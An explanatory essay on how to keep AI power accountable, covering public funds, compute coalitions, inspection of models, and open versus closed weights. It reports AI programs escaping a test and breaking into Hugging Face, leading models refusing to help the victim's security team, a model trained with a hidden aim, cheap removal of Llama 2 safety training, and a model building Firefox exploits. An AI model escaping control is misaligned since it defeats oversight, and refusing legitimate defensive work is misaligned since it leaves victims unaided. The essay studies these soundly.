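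A public fund would be more practical. Norway invests its oil revenue in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant, and parliament decides how much to spend. A similar fund that owned data centres would give citizens an income and some say in how the data centres are used. But citizens would control the fund only through parliament, so if they lost control of parliament, their ownership would be nominal.

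*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies pool their land, power, capital and supply chains. It notes that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less compute than a single Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Allies could therefore gain a good deal by issuing permits faster. But in a coalition where the United States has most of the chips, the other members would still depend on its goodwill, as Fable 5's foreign customers did in June.

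Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put more weight on rules. They want developers to build models that refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's own executives. They also want companies to publish the principles their models follow, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share information about what their systems can do. These rules cost little compared with building data centres, and honest developers have reason to welcome them.

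The success of an inspection depends on what inspectors can see. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not. An inspector therefore needs access to a model's weights or training data, which companies guard closely. Inspection by government alone would do little to stop a head of government who was planning a coup, so parliaments, courts or independent bodies would need some access as well.

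### Wide access and the risk of misuse

Two events in 2026 show why people disagree about restricting strong models. In July, OpenAI admitted that two of its AI programs had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Cain, the best American models refused to help Hugging Face's security team investigate, because their training against assisting with break-ins also stopped them from examining one. The team instead downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines to search Hugging Face's servers.

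A few months later, Epoch AI tested how a newer model in the same series, GLM 5.3, could help an attacker. When programmers repair a flaw in a browser, the repair can show where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 used such repairs, before they reached users, to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox. The victim got help from an open-weight model after closed models refused, and criminals can get the same help.

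Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access. They argue that efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands will eventually fail, and that in the meantime they concentrate power in the few companies that governments trust. If everyone depends on those companies' models, one flaw can also affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses. For example, a request for a persuasive e-mail may not reveal whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but the recipient's mail service can check the sender and the links. They would presumably respond to the Firefox result by calling for repairs to reach users faster, which would protect users from human attackers too.

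Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and hostile states. They compare the most dangerous AI to the material for nuclear weapons. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't withdraw it after discovering a problem, as it could with a closed model. People can also undo the training that makes an open model refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

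Which side is right depends largely on the worst thing a single user could do. If 100 million people can use a model and one in a million of them wants to kill as many people as possible, there are 100 such users. Safeguards that stop each of them 99% of the time would still leave a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Society can absorb successful attempts at fraud because each does limited harm. One success could do far more harm if a model could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, though the amateur would still need a laboratory, materials and skill.

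The case for wide access is therefore stronger in computing, where defence is easier, than in biology. Even in computing, it matters who gets access first. More than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If open-weight models trail by six to nine months, keeping a dangerous ability from the public gives defenders about that long to prepare. The time is useful only if they have the ability themselves and use it to find and repair their own weak points.

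OpenAI's plan to start with trusted testers follows this reasoning. It is a sensible compromise as long as the restriction ends once open models have caught up, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the testers. An independent body could choose them and include hospitals, small companies and foreign users whom a developer might overlook. Even Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, could not get help from the best American models after a break-in, and a rural water company would probably have known less about the alternatives.
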